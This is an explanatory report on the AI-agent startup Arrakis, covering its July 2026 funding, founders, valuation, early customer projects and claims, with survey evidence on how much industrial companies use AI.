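# Arrakis and its $38 million launch: AI agents for industrial companies

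## What is Arrakis, and what did it announce in July 2026?

Arrakis is a startup in London and Paris that builds AI agents for industrial companies and installs them in the software those companies already use. Rafael Quintanilla, a former investor at the venture capital firm Accel, founded it in January 2026 with a handful of co-founders, two of them from Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments and large businesses. On 22 July 2026, Arrakis launched publicly and announced that it had raised about $38 million. It lists its markets as aerospace, energy, logistics, manufacturing, construction and telecommunications.

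Nearly everything public about Arrakis comes from people with a stake in it. The company issued a press release, and the Accel partner De Rycker (2026) explained why her firm invested in *Tackling Industrial AI's Last Mile Problem*. Quintanilla also gave an interview to Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), who used it in *Arrakis, betting AI's biggest payoff is in industrial sectors not office work* to report the company's valuation and its number of staff and customers. None of these figures is in the press release. Most other press coverage reworks these texts.

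Quintanilla calls the product an "operating system" for industry, using the term loosely for a layer of AI across a company's day-to-day operations. The press release also calls Arrakis an "AI deployment company", which is probably more accurate because Arrakis sells the labour of getting a system to work as well as the software. The German text of the release, which Arrakis (2026) published the same day, gives the company's full name as Arrakis Technologies, Inc. "Inc." usually indicates a company registered in the United States, though Arrakis describes itself as built in Europe.

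### Agents, tokens and the way into production

The company's products use language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text that produce text in reply to text. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over several steps by using tools such as databases, files and business software. After each step, the model receives the result and picks the next step. If a delivery of parts is late, a plain chatbot, which only produces replies, can draft an email to the supplier if someone pastes in the details. An agent with the right permissions can find the order in the purchasing system, compare the promised date with the production schedule, write to the supplier and record the answer.

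An agent typically uses many more tokens than a chatbot because the model has to process its instructions, the documents and the results of earlier steps again each time it chooses what to do. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, that model suppliers use to measure and bill usage. Quintanilla told Kahn that the executives he meets worry about token costs and about tying themselves to a single model supplier.

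Arrakis addresses both worries by making its platform model-agnostic, meaning that the underlying language model can be replaced with another supplier's. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their leading models but don't release the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. With an open-weight model, which press reports often call "open-source", anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own or rented computers. The French company Mistral and several Chinese firms publish open-weight models. Arrakis usually starts a project on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models and later moves the customer to open-weight ones.

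A pilot is a limited trial in which an engineer can tidy the data beforehand and watch every run. A system is in production when people use it regularly for real work, and many systems never get that far. In production, the agent has to handle data nobody has tidied, it needs permission to access live records, and someone has to check what it did. People in the business call the work of getting from pilot to production the "last mile". It covers data, integration with existing software, permissions, checks and staff training.

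Arrakis employs forward-deployed engineers to do that work. These are software engineers who work inside a customer's organisation to build and adapt a system. OpenAI also has this role, and its advertisement for a London post, *Forward Deployed Engineer*, says the job covers finding out what the customer needs, designing and building the system, and launching it in production.

### From Accel to Arrakis

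Quintanilla had little industrial experience early in his career. According to his Accel staff profile, *Rafael Quintanilla*, he grew up between Switzerland and Spain, studied at King's College London and Imperial College London, and started work at Allfunds, a financial company in London. He then made early investments in startups across Europe, first at Speedinvest and later at New Wave. He joined Accel in 2022 to look after software, consumer and fintech businesses.

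Quintanilla got the idea for Arrakis during a later assignment at Accel. By Kahn's account, he was by then a vice president and spent most of a year travelling through the United States, Europe and the Middle East to work out the firm's view of defence and "industrial resilience". De Rycker names two companies from Quintanilla's time as an investor there, the defence startup Cambridge Aerospace and the business-software company Omnea. While travelling, Quintanilla saw what he calls "a huge gap". Accel was investing in AI companies such as Anthropic and Lovable, a Swedish firm whose product writes software from plain instructions, but the industrial companies he visited had few products of that kind. He concluded that most AI products served desk workers, that far more people make and move physical goods, and that serving them would bring a larger return, so he left to start a company.

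The story is plausible, but Quintanilla is the only source for it. He says he spent a year among industrial companies and found little AI in use. That could mean that suppliers had neglected the market, or that they had tried it and given up because the work is slow and expensive. Quintanilla took the first view. De Rycker's statement partly allows for the second, because she attributes the gap to old software, scattered systems and manual work. She also says that industrial companies do want AI.

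Of the other founders, Haroun Beltaifa was an executive at Palantir, Romain Fouilland also worked there, and Mikhail Galkov was an engineer at Delivery Hero, the German food-delivery company, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI and Datadog leaders back AI deployment startup Arrakis*. The press release names these three and Quintanilla as the founders. De Rycker adds a fifth, Chester Thompson, whom no other account of the launch mentions, and calls Galkov "Michael". Accel led the first funding round and should know who the founders are, but neither it nor Arrakis has explained the difference.

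Reports also differ on the founders' earlier employers. The release describes the founders as "alumni of Palantir, DeliveryHero, Revolut, Datadog and ASML". (Revolut is a financial-technology company, Datadog sells software for monitoring computer systems, and ASML makes the machines that print computer chips.) UKTN's *AI startup Arrakis emerges from stealth with £22.5m round* attributes the whole list to Galkov, which looks like a misreading. No other report ties Revolut, Datadog or ASML to a particular founder. De Rycker attributes a similar list, which also includes ElevenLabs, KKR and Uber, to the founders and the early team together, and that is the more likely meaning of the release.

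More of the staff came from Palantir than from any other employer on these lists. Quintanilla told Kahn he thought half his team had come from there, including a former head of its procurement and supply-chain team. In a company of about 15, that would be seven or eight people.

### Two rounds in half a year

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies, usually in stages. *Innovation finance definitions* (2023), a Council for Science and Technology glossary for people who advise the British government, describes seed funding as deals of €1 million to €4 million for companies typically under two years old. A Series A, a company's first full round of venture capital, usually comes within five years of founding and often amounts to €4 million to €15 million.

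Arrakis raised its seed round and Series A within about half a year. According to The Next Web's *Arrakis emerges from stealth with $38 million to bring AI to factories*, Accel led the $7.5 million seed round, which closed in March 2026. Blossom Capital, a London venture capital firm, then led the $30 million Series A. A round of that size would count as a Series B by the glossary's ranges, which are three years old and lower than today's.

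The company spent these months in stealth, without publicising its product, customers or funding. NFX's *Rafael Quintanilla*, an entry in a directory of investors, lists him as chief executive of an unnamed "Stealth Company". But Jack & Jill's *Founding Forward Deployed Engineer (+ Equity) at Arrakis Technologies* (2026), an advertisement by an AI recruitment service dated 14 March, named the company four months before the launch. It sought an engineer for an "Accel-backed" team and promised work at sites "from commodity trading floors to manufacturing plants". The July announcement does not mention trading floors.

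That advertisement also helps explain why Arrakis says it raised the money in six months, while Tech.eu says "just over three months". They seem to count from different points. Arrakis launched in July, a little over six months after its founding in January. The seed round came after the founding, and the wording of the advertisement implies that Accel had committed by 14 March. A little over three months from then is the second half of June, so the Series A investors may well have agreed terms some weeks before the announcement. Arrakis has not published the closing date.

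### Who put the money in

Accel and three smaller investors, GFC, MainObject and Rerail, joined Blossom in the Series A. Rerail, at least, probably holds only a small stake. It is a $20 million fund run by Anthony Danon, and Finextra reported when the fund closed that it would invest $200,000 to $500,000 in each company. If Rerail kept to that range, it supplied less than 2% of the round. Danon focuses on financial technology, which he defines broadly enough to include logistics.

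Three individuals also backed the Series A, according to the press release. Olivier Pomel founded and runs Datadog. Olivier Godement is head of business products at OpenAI. Junaid Hussein (Tech.eu has "Hussain") founded Cambridge Aerospace, one of the companies from Quintanilla's years at Accel. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), describes such angel investors as generally wealthy people who invest their own money directly in young businesses, usually early on. How much each of the three invested is unknown. Godement's position is curious because OpenAI loses business whenever Arrakis moves a customer from its models to an open-weight one.

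The two lead investors' decisions deserve different weight as evidence about Arrakis. Accel backed Quintanilla, who had worked at the firm for years, when Arrakis was at most three months old and could have had little to show. De Rycker told Kahn that she was betting on the founder as much as on the market. Her investment is good evidence that a former employer thinks highly of Quintanilla, but weak evidence that industrial companies want the product. Blossom invested later, when there were customers to ask. Blossom's managing partner, Ophelia Brown, cites early demand as a reason for investing, but the firm has not made public what it learned from those customers.

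### What the valuation implies

The two rounds total $37.5 million, which Arrakis rounds to "around $38 million" and Tech.eu, in one place, to "nearly $40m". UKTN gives a total of £28.5 million, slightly more than the £28.1 million its figures for the two rounds add up to (£22.5 million and £5.6 million), presumably because someone converted the rounded $38 million.

A post-money valuation is the agreed value of a company including the money just invested. Quintanilla told Kahn that the Series A valued Arrakis at $140 million post-money. Two further figures follow:

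- $140 million − $30 million = $110 million, the value the investors put on the company before their money went in.
- $30 million ÷ $140 million = 21.4%, the share of the company that the new money bought.

The earlier shareholders kept the remaining 78.6%. Someone who owned 30% of Arrakis before the round would own about 23.6% after it, which investors call dilution. These figures assume that the investors spent the whole $30 million on newly issued shares, as they normally do in such a round. Blossom's stake must be smaller than 21%, since Accel and the others bought part of the round.

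For a sense of scale, *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (Walker, 2026) gives medians for software companies that raised money in the six months to July 2026. The figures come from Carta, whose software keeps shareholder records for startups, most of them American.

| | Seed round | Series A |
|---|---|---|
| Arrakis: money raised | $7.5 million | $30 million |
| Carta median: money raised | $4.1 million | $14.4 million |
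| Arrakis: post-money valuation | not published | $140 million |
| Carta median: valuation | $24.3 million | $80 million |

Walker does not specify whether these valuations include the new money, but they are close to the late-2025 post-money medians of $24 million and $78.7 million in *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations* (Dowd, 2026). If they do include it, Arrakis raised about twice the usual Series A at 1.75 times the usual valuation. The investors took a slightly larger share than normal, 21% against a median of 18%.

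Part of the difference is that AI companies tend to get higher valuations. Walker (2026), in *State of Private Markets*, found that in 2025 the median AI company at Series A was valued 38% higher than the median company outside AI. Raising the $80 million by 38% gives about $110 million. This overcorrects, because Walker's software companies already include AI firms, yet Arrakis's $140 million is still well above it. So Arrakis was expensive even for an AI company, though hardly an outlier in a year of record prices. Some of its competitors have raised several times as much.

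Arrakis has not published its seed valuation, so outsiders can't tell how fast the company's price rose. If Accel and any other seed investors took 18%, the median share according to Carta, their $7.5 million would have valued the company at about $42 million in March. The summer valuation of $110 million would be more than two and a half times that. The real figure could be a good deal higher or lower.

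Revenue is the more serious omission. A valuation of $140 million is 70 times annual sales if Arrakis takes in $2 million a year and 14 times if it takes in $10 million, and Arrakis has published nothing that indicates which is closer. The valuation is based on what a small group of investors agreed to pay for about a fifth of the company.

### Staff and expansion

Arrakis had roughly 15 employees and five customers in July 2026, according to Kahn. It plans to triple its staff to about 45 and open offices in New York and the Middle East. It will also spend money on the platform and its security, according to the press release, which mentions a first customer in the United States. Both offices would be in regions that Quintanilla toured for Accel.

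Arrakis has so far raised a little over $800,000 for each of its 45 employees. How long the money lasts depends on salaries, computing costs and customer revenue, none of which Arrakis has disclosed. UKTN's 24 July report is among the last on the company, and no newer figures for staff, customers or funding seem to have come out by early December. It is not publicly known whether hiring has gone to plan or whether either office has opened.

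## What does Arrakis build for a customer, and what has it achieved?

Arrakis gives a customer engineers who work inside the customer's company, a software platform that runs the agents, and help from a research team that adapts language models to industrial work. De Rycker describes the offer this way, and the same three parts appear in the press release and in a short profile of Arrakis on the website of F4 Fund, a venture capital fund.

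The engineers learn how the customer does a piece of work, which programs and files it uses, and where an agent could take over a step. The F4 Fund profile calls them "embedded vertical teams" (a vertical is a single industry, such as energy), so Arrakis may intend to have a team for each industry. It can't have got far with that, because even if all 15 or so employees, including Quintanilla, worked on customer projects, there would be only about three people for each of the five customers.

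The platform is the part Arrakis can reuse across customers, but few details about it are public. According to the profile, customers can build, run and manage agents on it and change the underlying model. De Rycker also calls it "sovereign", referring to the promise that a customer's data and intellectual property stay with the customer.

Descriptions of the research team differ. De Rycker writes that it "tunes models on each company's operational corpus", meaning it trains an existing model further on one customer's records and documents. In the press release, Arrakis offers "applied AI research tuned to industrial operations", which could be general research that serves every customer. Tuning a model for each customer would be far more work for a company of this size. Arrakis has not published an example of a tuned model.

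### What "operating system" means here

Arrakis's recruitment advertisements call its product Arrakis OS. OS stands for operating system, the kind of software, such as Windows, that manages a computer's hardware and runs its other programs. Arrakis OS is a layer between the language models and the business software a customer already has. If a manufacturer keeps its orders in one program and its stock records in another, both stay in place and the agent works with them. Arrakis says in the release that this avoids "multi-year migrations", the slow and expensive projects in which a company replaces its main software.

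Agents usually reach such a program through an API, an interface that lets one piece of software request data or actions from another. Jack & Jill therefore asked for engineers who had built complex integrations with APIs and databases. Old software often has no usable API, so the engineers have to use exported files or read the database directly, which probably takes up much of their time.

Nothing that Arrakis has published describes agents that control machines, and its known projects don't touch operational technology, the computers and controllers that monitor or run physical equipment. Quintanilla told Kahn that for an aircraft maker, for example, Arrakis would leave the engineering of the aircraft to others and "take care of everything around it". That presumably means purchasing, planning, supplier correspondence and finance. In the press release, he describes the "Operating System"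 as an ambition, so it isn't yet a finished product that runs a factory.

### What the job advertisements add

The recruitment advertisements give the most concrete account of the daily work. The new engineer would "map complex workflows", recording who does what, in which order and with which program, and then install Arrakis OS in "live environments like trading floors and procurement hubs". Another version, Jack & Jill's *Founding Forward Deployed Engineer at Arrakis Technologies*, adds that the engineer would revise the system in quick rounds as plant managers and traders respond to it. In both versions, the engineer also reports back to the platform team so that a solution for one customer can become part of the product for all customers.

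In its March advertisement, Arrakis also promised the chance of "defining deployment doctrine from scratch". It evidently had no settled method then, four months before it told the press about its playbook. That is normal for a two-month-old company, but it means the method has had very little testing.

These job advertisements were meant to attract applicants. They show which customers Arrakis expected or hoped to serve, but they are not evidence that it has installed anything on a trading floor. Trading floors and procurement hubs are also offices, even at mining, shipping or refining companies.

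### The shipping company's spreadsheet

Only one project is public in any detail. Quintanilla told Kahn about a shipping company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, which he said he could not name because of a non-disclosure agreement. The company could see its cash flow, the money coming in and going out, once a month, and the aim was to see it every day. Arrakis's engineers rebuilt the spreadsheet that the company's operators already used. AI now fills in the data, the operators correct it, and the system "learns and starts to codify the knowledge of those operators". (In shipping, an operator is usually someone ashore who manages ships' voyages, though Kahn does not define the word.)

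Starting from the operators' own spreadsheet was sensible. Its columns show which figures they need, and people who have used a layout for years will quickly notice a wrong number in it. They also need less training than they would for a new program.

Kahn does not report how the system turns a correction into reusable knowledge. *Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, a Google Cloud framework with a working example for invoices. An expert reviews a case that the agent got wrong and explains the correction in ordinary language. A second agent drafts a rule that sets out a change and the conditions for making it. Software tests the rule on other cases to check whether it would alter any correct results, and the expert then approves or rejects it. Approved rules change the agent's output after the agent has finished, so the model stays the same. The system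 keeps the original output beside the corrected one, which makes a bad rule easy to spot and remove.

Arrakis may do something quite different, but the Google Cloud design is a reasonable basis for following a single invented entry through the loop. A ship is due in port on 12 March. The port agent, a local firm that arranges tugs, pilots and a berth, emails an estimate of $80,000 for the visit. The shipping company always pays this firm 80% of the estimate three days before the ship arrives and the rest 45 days after, but nobody has ever written that down.

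| Step | The invented entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI fills in a line of the spreadsheet | $80,000 out on 12 March | Kahn reports that AI fills in the data; the email as its source is a guess |
| An operator corrects the line | $64,000 out on 9 March and $16,000 out on 26 April | Kahn reports that operators make corrections |
| The system turns the correction into a rule | For this port agent: 80% three days before arrival, 20% 45 days after | Kahn reports that the system codifies knowledge; the form of the rule is a guess |
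| Software tests the rule on earlier port visits and the operator approves it | The rule matches the payments made for past visits | Reconstruction, following Omran and colleagues |
| The system applies the rule to the next visit, with an estimate of $50,000 and arrival on 2 June | $40,000 out on 30 May and $10,000 out on 17 July | Reconstruction |

The AI's first attempt would do little harm in a monthly report, where the March total would be $16,000 too high. In a daily report, the company would seem to have $64,000 more than it did from 9 to 11 March, and $16,000 less from 12 March to 25 April. The operators' unwritten knowledge therefore matters more when figures are daily rather than monthly, which may be why Quintanilla emphasizes their corrections so strongly.

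### How hard it is to learn from a correction

The operator in the example changed one line without explaining whether the change should apply to this port agent, every agent in that port or every port visit. If the company pays most other agents in full before arrival, applying the correction to all of them would create dozens of bad entries. *Decision Context* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from their users, treats deciding how widely a correction applies as the hard part of the problem, and storing an instruction, such as which measure of revenue to use for large customers, as trivial by comparison.

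Some knowledge does not fit into a rule. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (2026) describes a project that built an agent from experts' knowledge. The developers could turn clear if-then logic into program code, but they had to put an expert's judgement about how best to draw a chart into the model's instructions or into notes for the model to look up. The 80/20 payment split belongs in code, but an operator's sense that a certain client pays late whenever freight rates fall is closer to the chart expert's judgement, and a model may or may not apply it well.

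Agents also ignore corrections they have been given. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TellOnce* with agents that write software. Their 19 tasks included 29 checks of whether an agent followed a preference that a user had expressed in an earlier correction. Six models passed an average of 31.6% of the checks when they received no rules and 55.0% with all the rules in plain language. Giving them only the rules relevant to the task did not help (54.0%). The average rose to 70.1% when each rule specified where it applied and a checker compared the agent's work against it. Some agents repeated the correct rule in their plan and then failed to follow it.

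A spreadsheet should be easier than the experiment, because ordinary code can check an amount or a date exactly, while many of the experiment's preferences concerned style or working habits. But the results are a good reason to ask Arrakis how often its customers' operators have to correct the same mistake twice. If these repeat corrections don't become less frequent over the first few months, the system is not learning much, regardless of what it has stored.

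It would also help to know where the system keeps what it learns. Rules stored outside the model, as in the Google Cloud framework, still work after Arrakis moves the customer to another model, but the research team would have to repeat any training it had done on the old model.

Kahn describes the aim of the shipping project and Arrakis's approach, but not the outcome. The press release mentions customers with "real-time visibility into previously manual operational and financial processes", which may refer to the same company. It is unclear from either account whether the spreadsheet is in production or still a pilot, how accurate the daily figures are, or how much time the operators spend on corrections. The time spent on corrections could decide whether the project was worthwhile. If an operator used to spend two days a month on the spreadsheet and now spends 20 minutes on it every working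 day, the saving is about nine hours a month. At 45 minutes a day, the operator saves no time, and the only gain is more up-to-date figures.

### Head office first, then the field

Quintanilla told Kahn that the playbook "always starts with HQ, prove the value, move to field operations" once the customer asks for it. He didn't explain this order in detail, but there are plausible reasons for it. Head-office work already happens in software, which an agent can read from and write to. A clerk can usually correct a wrong spreadsheet entry before it does any harm, which is harder with a wrong instruction to a warehouse crew. The executives who decide on the next contract also work at head office, so they will see the results themselves.

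This order of work doesn't fit the company's pitch well. Arrakis says it serves people who run physical operations, not desk workers, but its one detailed case is a finance spreadsheet, and its best-known result is in purchasing, which is also mostly desk work. The public evidence suggests that Arrakis has so far built AI for the desk workers of industrial companies. That could still be a good business, and a shipping company's cash flow does depend on what its ships are doing. But no published case shows a customer that has moved on to using Arrakis in the field, and the claim that the larger return lies there is untested.

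Starting small also suits the buyers. Quintanilla said chief executives are tired of suppliers who won't commit to short deadlines, and a few engineers can finish a single spreadsheet in weeks.

### Why family firms have been the easiest customers

Quintanilla called it "an open secret" that Arrakis has done best with family-controlled businesses. He told Kahn that their owners think long term, can push a project through from the top, and are open to a relationship beyond a single contract. The Next Web instead says it is because these firms decide on purchases faster than listed corporations with several layers of approval.

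The point about authority probably matters most for this kind of product. An agent that handles purchasing needs data from the purchasing department, access rights from IT and payment rules from finance. Each can hold up a project for months without formally refusing. An owner who wants the agent can tell all three to cooperate. The long view also helps, because a young supplier's first version will likely need a lot of correction before it saves anyone time.

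Arrakis's publicity, however, features customers listed in New York. These customers may also be family-controlled, since families can keep control of listed companies, as often happens in shipping. Arrakis has not disclosed how many of its five customers are family-controlled, and the claim of "best traction" may be based on two or three contracts. It is also unclear whether what works with an owner who can simply give the order will work at a large corporation with no such person.

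### Five customers and eight countries

The Next Web describes the five customers as "paying", a detail missing from both Kahn's article and the press release. This is probably true, but the payments could be anything from a trial fee to a multi-year contract.

De Rycker writes of "significant customer demand across eight countries, including the US". That could include countries where companies have asked for a meeting, or every country where an existing customer has a site. Five customers with one country each would account for at most five of the eight. The press release does not include the figure of eight.

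In the release, Arrakis claims New York-listed customers "across the energy, logistics, and industrial sectors", which implies that at least two and probably three of the five are listed there. If its first American customer is still the only one, at least one of the listed customers must be a foreign company whose shares trade in New York. A New York listing is therefore a sign that a customer is fairly large and publishes audited accounts, but it is weak evidence of Arrakis's progress in the American market.

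Arrakis lists more industries than the evidence supports. A closing paragraph in the release describes work with customers in energy, logistics, aerospace, telecommunications and manufacturing. That would be one industry per customer, unless some customers are counted in more than one. The paragraph omits construction, which Arrakis lists among its markets elsewhere in the release.

Even so, five customers in half a year is a respectable start for a company with 15 employees that sells to large industrial firms, which tend to buy slowly. The company's age also limits what anyone can know about the results. It was about six months old when it announced them in July, so no customer could have used its agents for much longer than that, and most had probably used them for less.

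### The 90% cut in procurement time

The most impressive result in the announcement is a 90% reduction in procurement cycle times. The procurement cycle is the time a purchase takes, often counted from an employee's request until the order goes to the supplier. If a company needed 20 days for this, a 90% cut would leave two:

20 days × (1 − 0.90) = 2 days

Such a drop is quite possible, because a purchase spends most of its 20 days waiting for a manager to read the request, for someone to handle a supplier's quote that arrived on a Friday afternoon, or for someone to copy figures from one program into another. An agent that sends reminders and processes each quote as it arrives could remove much of this waiting without anybody working faster.

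The same improvement can produce very different percentages, though, depending on when the measurement ends. If delivery takes another 40 days after the order, the whole purchase falls from 60 days to 42, a cut of 30%. Arrakis has not specified which endpoint it used.

Which purchases are counted matters just as much. If the agent handles half of a company's purchases and cuts those from 20 days to two, while the rest still take 20, the average falls to 11 days, or by 45%. The agent's vendor could truthfully advertise a 90% reduction for the purchases the agent handled. Those purchases might also be the simple ones, such as repeat orders from a regular supplier, which were never the main problem.

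Arrakis has not published the customer's name, the cycle time before the agent arrived, the number of purchases behind the figure, or the length of the measurement. The press release attributes the result to "customers" in general, while The Next Web attributes it to one client, which seems more likely for such a precise number. Both versions come from Arrakis, as does De Rycker's, and no customer has publicly confirmed any of them. A company with five customers will naturally announce its best result, so the typical one is probably lower.

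It is also hard to know what caused the cut in time. Engineers who map a purchasing process may find that two of its five approvals serve no purpose, and the customer can then drop them without using AI. A comparison with similar purchases that went through the new process without an agent would separate the agent's effect from that of the process change. The customer may not care which one saved the time, but it matters a lot to Arrakis, because software can repeat its part of the saving at the next customer at little cost, while engineers have to redo their work.

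There is no public information about errors or cost either. A purchase can go through in two days because the agent works well, or because nobody compares a third supplier's price any more. Saving eighteen days matters a great deal if a ship is out of service until the part arrives, and hardly at all if the order is for office chairs.

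## Is working AI as rare in industry as Arrakis says?

Much of the argument for Arrakis depends on two numbers. Quintanilla told Kahn that most AI investment has gone to "the 30% of workers behind a desk", while the real return lies in "the 70% running industrial operations". De Rycker writes that fewer than 10% of enterprises have agents in production at scale. Neither gives a source. Official surveys find less AI in factories, transport and construction than in software and banking. But 70% is far too high for the share of workers in industrial jobs, and the survey De Rycker most likely relied on found more than twice her percentage of companies expanding their use of agents.

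### Who the 70% are

Manufacturing employed more than 30 million people in the European Union in 2023, construction 14 million and transport 10 million, according to the OECD's *AI in manufacturing*. Together that is about 54 million people, or 27% of the EU's roughly 200 million workers. Energy and mining would add a few million at most. The total includes desk workers such as accountants, buyers and planners.

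A share near 70% is believable if it counts everyone who works away from a desk. But most of those people are nurses, shop assistants, cooks, cleaners and so on, and Arrakis doesn't sell to hospitals or restaurants.

Even a correct share of workers wouldn't show where the return is. For example, an invented haulage company might have 700 drivers and warehouse staff and 300 office staff. If agents took over 5% of the hours worked on the road and in the warehouse, mostly forms and messages, and 25% of the office hours, the company would save the equivalent of 35 jobs in the field and 75 in the office, although the field has more than twice as many people. Field operations could still bring the larger return, since avoiding one stoppage on a production line may be worth more than a year of saved paperwork.

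There doesn't seem to be an official figure for how AI spending divides between desk work and field work. The nearest substitute is a count of businesses using AI in each function. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from about 117,000 American businesses, collected between November 2025 and February 2026. Among those using AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the functions least likely to use it. So Quintanilla is probably right about the direction of the spending, although these figures don't measure how much businesses spent. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted responded, so the exact percentages may also be unreliable.

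"Neglected" describes industry's recent history with AI better than its longer history. Manufacturers have used early forms of AI for more than 40 years, according to the OECD. Today they typically use AI to predict machine failures from sensor readings and to find defective parts with cameras. Eastwood's *The who, what, and where of AI adoption in America* describes an earlier study of American companies, which found AI use clustered in large firms and in industries such as manufacturing and health care. Offices overtook factories later, when language models made AI useful for reading and writing. The gap Quintanilla saw is mainly in products built on those models.

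### Whether the return is larger in operations

His claim about returns has some support. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. Among respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management, 41% said it had cut costs there over the past year. The figure was 37% for manufacturing and 28% for IT. Most of the savings were small. The 37% in manufacturing includes 28% who reported cuts of 10% or less. Companies that already use AI in a factory may be the ones with the most to gain from it, and McKinsey sells advice on AI.

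Other evidence points to larger gains in office work. TechInformed reports that a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found that labour productivity gains differ by sector, with the strongest growth expected in highly skilled services and finance. Both results can be true, because a company can save a little money in its warehouse while a bank gets much more work out of each analyst.

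*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the association of European chambers of commerce, found that higher AI use goes with higher labour productivity. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation. Image recognition includes the cameras that check parts, so the finding supports AI in factories more clearly than it supports agents that work in spreadsheets and purchasing systems. Colajanni used a fixed-effects regression, which removes differences between the units compared that stay constant over time. This method can't rule out that businesses bought AI because they were already doing well.

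The two known Arrakis projects, in cash flow and purchasing, can't settle the question, because both are desk work.

### What the official surveys found

The American figures below, except the one for manufacturing, come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Most of the European figures come from data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, which uses data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The British figures come from the national statistics office, the ONS, except for transport. For transport, IADS's *Wholesale and retail businesses slower to adopt AI than other sectors* ranks ONS results, with only transport and construction below retail's 15.7%.

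| Businesses using AI | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | To 3 May 2026 | 2025 | June 2026 |
| All businesses | 19.8% | 20.0% | About 35% |
| Information and communication | 39.7% | Over 60% | 58% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | Not covered | Not covered |
| Manufacturing | About 12% (late 2025) | About 17% | No figure here |
| Electricity and utilities | No figure here | 34% | No figure here |
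| Transport and storage | No figure here | Below 12% | Below 15.7% |
| Construction | No figure here | Below 12% | 13% |

The columns are not comparable. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks, and it includes the smallest firms. ONS counts businesses that use at least one AI technology. Its 35% figure covers only businesses with 10 or more employees, and its survey excludes finance (ONS, 2026). The EU survey also leaves out businesses with fewer than 10 employees, according to EU Reporter.

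Industries rank in much the same order in each column, though, with information companies far ahead and transport and construction near the bottom. European utilities use AI far more than the average business, although Arrakis lists energy as a neglected market.

AI adoption among European manufacturers was probably 17.3% in 2025, slightly below the 20.0% average for all sectors. Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* dates the 17.3% to 2024, when the average was 13.5%, but its figures for construction and transport match the pattern in the 2025 data.

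The evidence on British transport is even less clear. In *Transport & storage firms boost AI use by 11 points*, Mitchell (2026) reported that 27.1% of these firms used AI in spring, which is hard to reconcile with a figure below 15.7% in June. Someone may have calculated the 27.1% by subtracting the 72.9% of firms that don't use AI from 100%, which would count every "not sure" as a yes.

### AI in industrial companies, but not in production

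A change in the American question gives the best clue to where manufacturers use AI. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then switched to "any of its business functions". Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that the share of manufacturers answering yes jumped by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%. The two levels follow from that:

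- 7.5 ÷ 1.59 = 4.7%, the share under the old wording
- 4.7 + 7.5 = 12.2%, the share under the new wording

In professional services, such as law and consulting, the same change raised the share by only 47%. Real growth between the two surveys may explain some of the increase, but hardly all of it. More than half of the American manufacturers that use AI apparently don't consider it part of production. European manufacturers look similar. Inzonex's *How EU manufacturers use AI* finds that they use it for marketing and sales as often as for production.

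So the gap Quintanilla describes exists within industrial companies, where offices have started using AI but operations mostly haven't. His plan to start at head office and move out to the field therefore sounds sensible, but it means Arrakis starts where it has the most competition from ordinary chatbots.

Employees are also further along than their employers. Allen cites a survey of individuals in which 41% of American workers used generative AI, which produces text or images, for their jobs in November 2025. In manufacturing, the share had risen by 14.5 percentage points in a year, or about 58%. That implies an increase from 25% to between 39% and 40%, close to the national average but well below finance's 63%. Many of these manufacturing workers presumably sit in offices, and using a chatbot once is enough to count, but with about two in five using AI at work, it is hard to call the workforce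 untouched by it.

Averages over all businesses also understate AI use among the large companies that Arrakis sells to. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% used AI in the American survey and 49% in the British one. The newest national result, from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), is 83% among enterprises with at least 100 employees. Among all Finnish enterprises, AI use rose from 38% to 55% in a year.

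Most of this use is shallow. Among large British businesses that use AI, only 9% told ONS they use it extensively, which comes to about 4% of all large British businesses:

0.49 × 0.09 = 0.044

Large businesses were also the most likely to be unsure how much they used it, so the true figure could be higher, and ONS had only just introduced the question. Still, if "working AI" means AI that a company relies on across its daily business, it is rare almost everywhere, including in many of the offices that Quintanilla considers well served.

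### Where the 10% comes from

De Rycker's figure most likely comes from McKinsey's 2025 survey of 1,993 people. According to McKinsey (2025), "no more than 10 percent of respondents" said their organisations were scaling agents in any given business function. McKinsey defined scaling as expanding the use of a technology within at least one function. PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* reports that 23% of respondents in the same survey said their organisations were scaling agents somewhere in the enterprise.

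The share of companies with agents in one particular function can be much lower than the share with agents anywhere in the company. Suppose one company has agents in IT, another in purchasing, and a third in customer service. All three have agents, but only one in three has them in each of those functions. De Rycker's sentence applies the lower figure to whole enterprises. She may have had another survey in mind, but if she meant this one, her claim was wrong when Accel published it.

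It was also about to become more outdated, because McKinsey repeated the survey between 4 May and 8 June 2026, with 1,719 respondents, and published the results in August, a month after the Arrakis launch. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. The average across both groups, weighted by number of respondents, is about 29%. McKinsey counted plain chatbots separately, so they don't inflate these figures.

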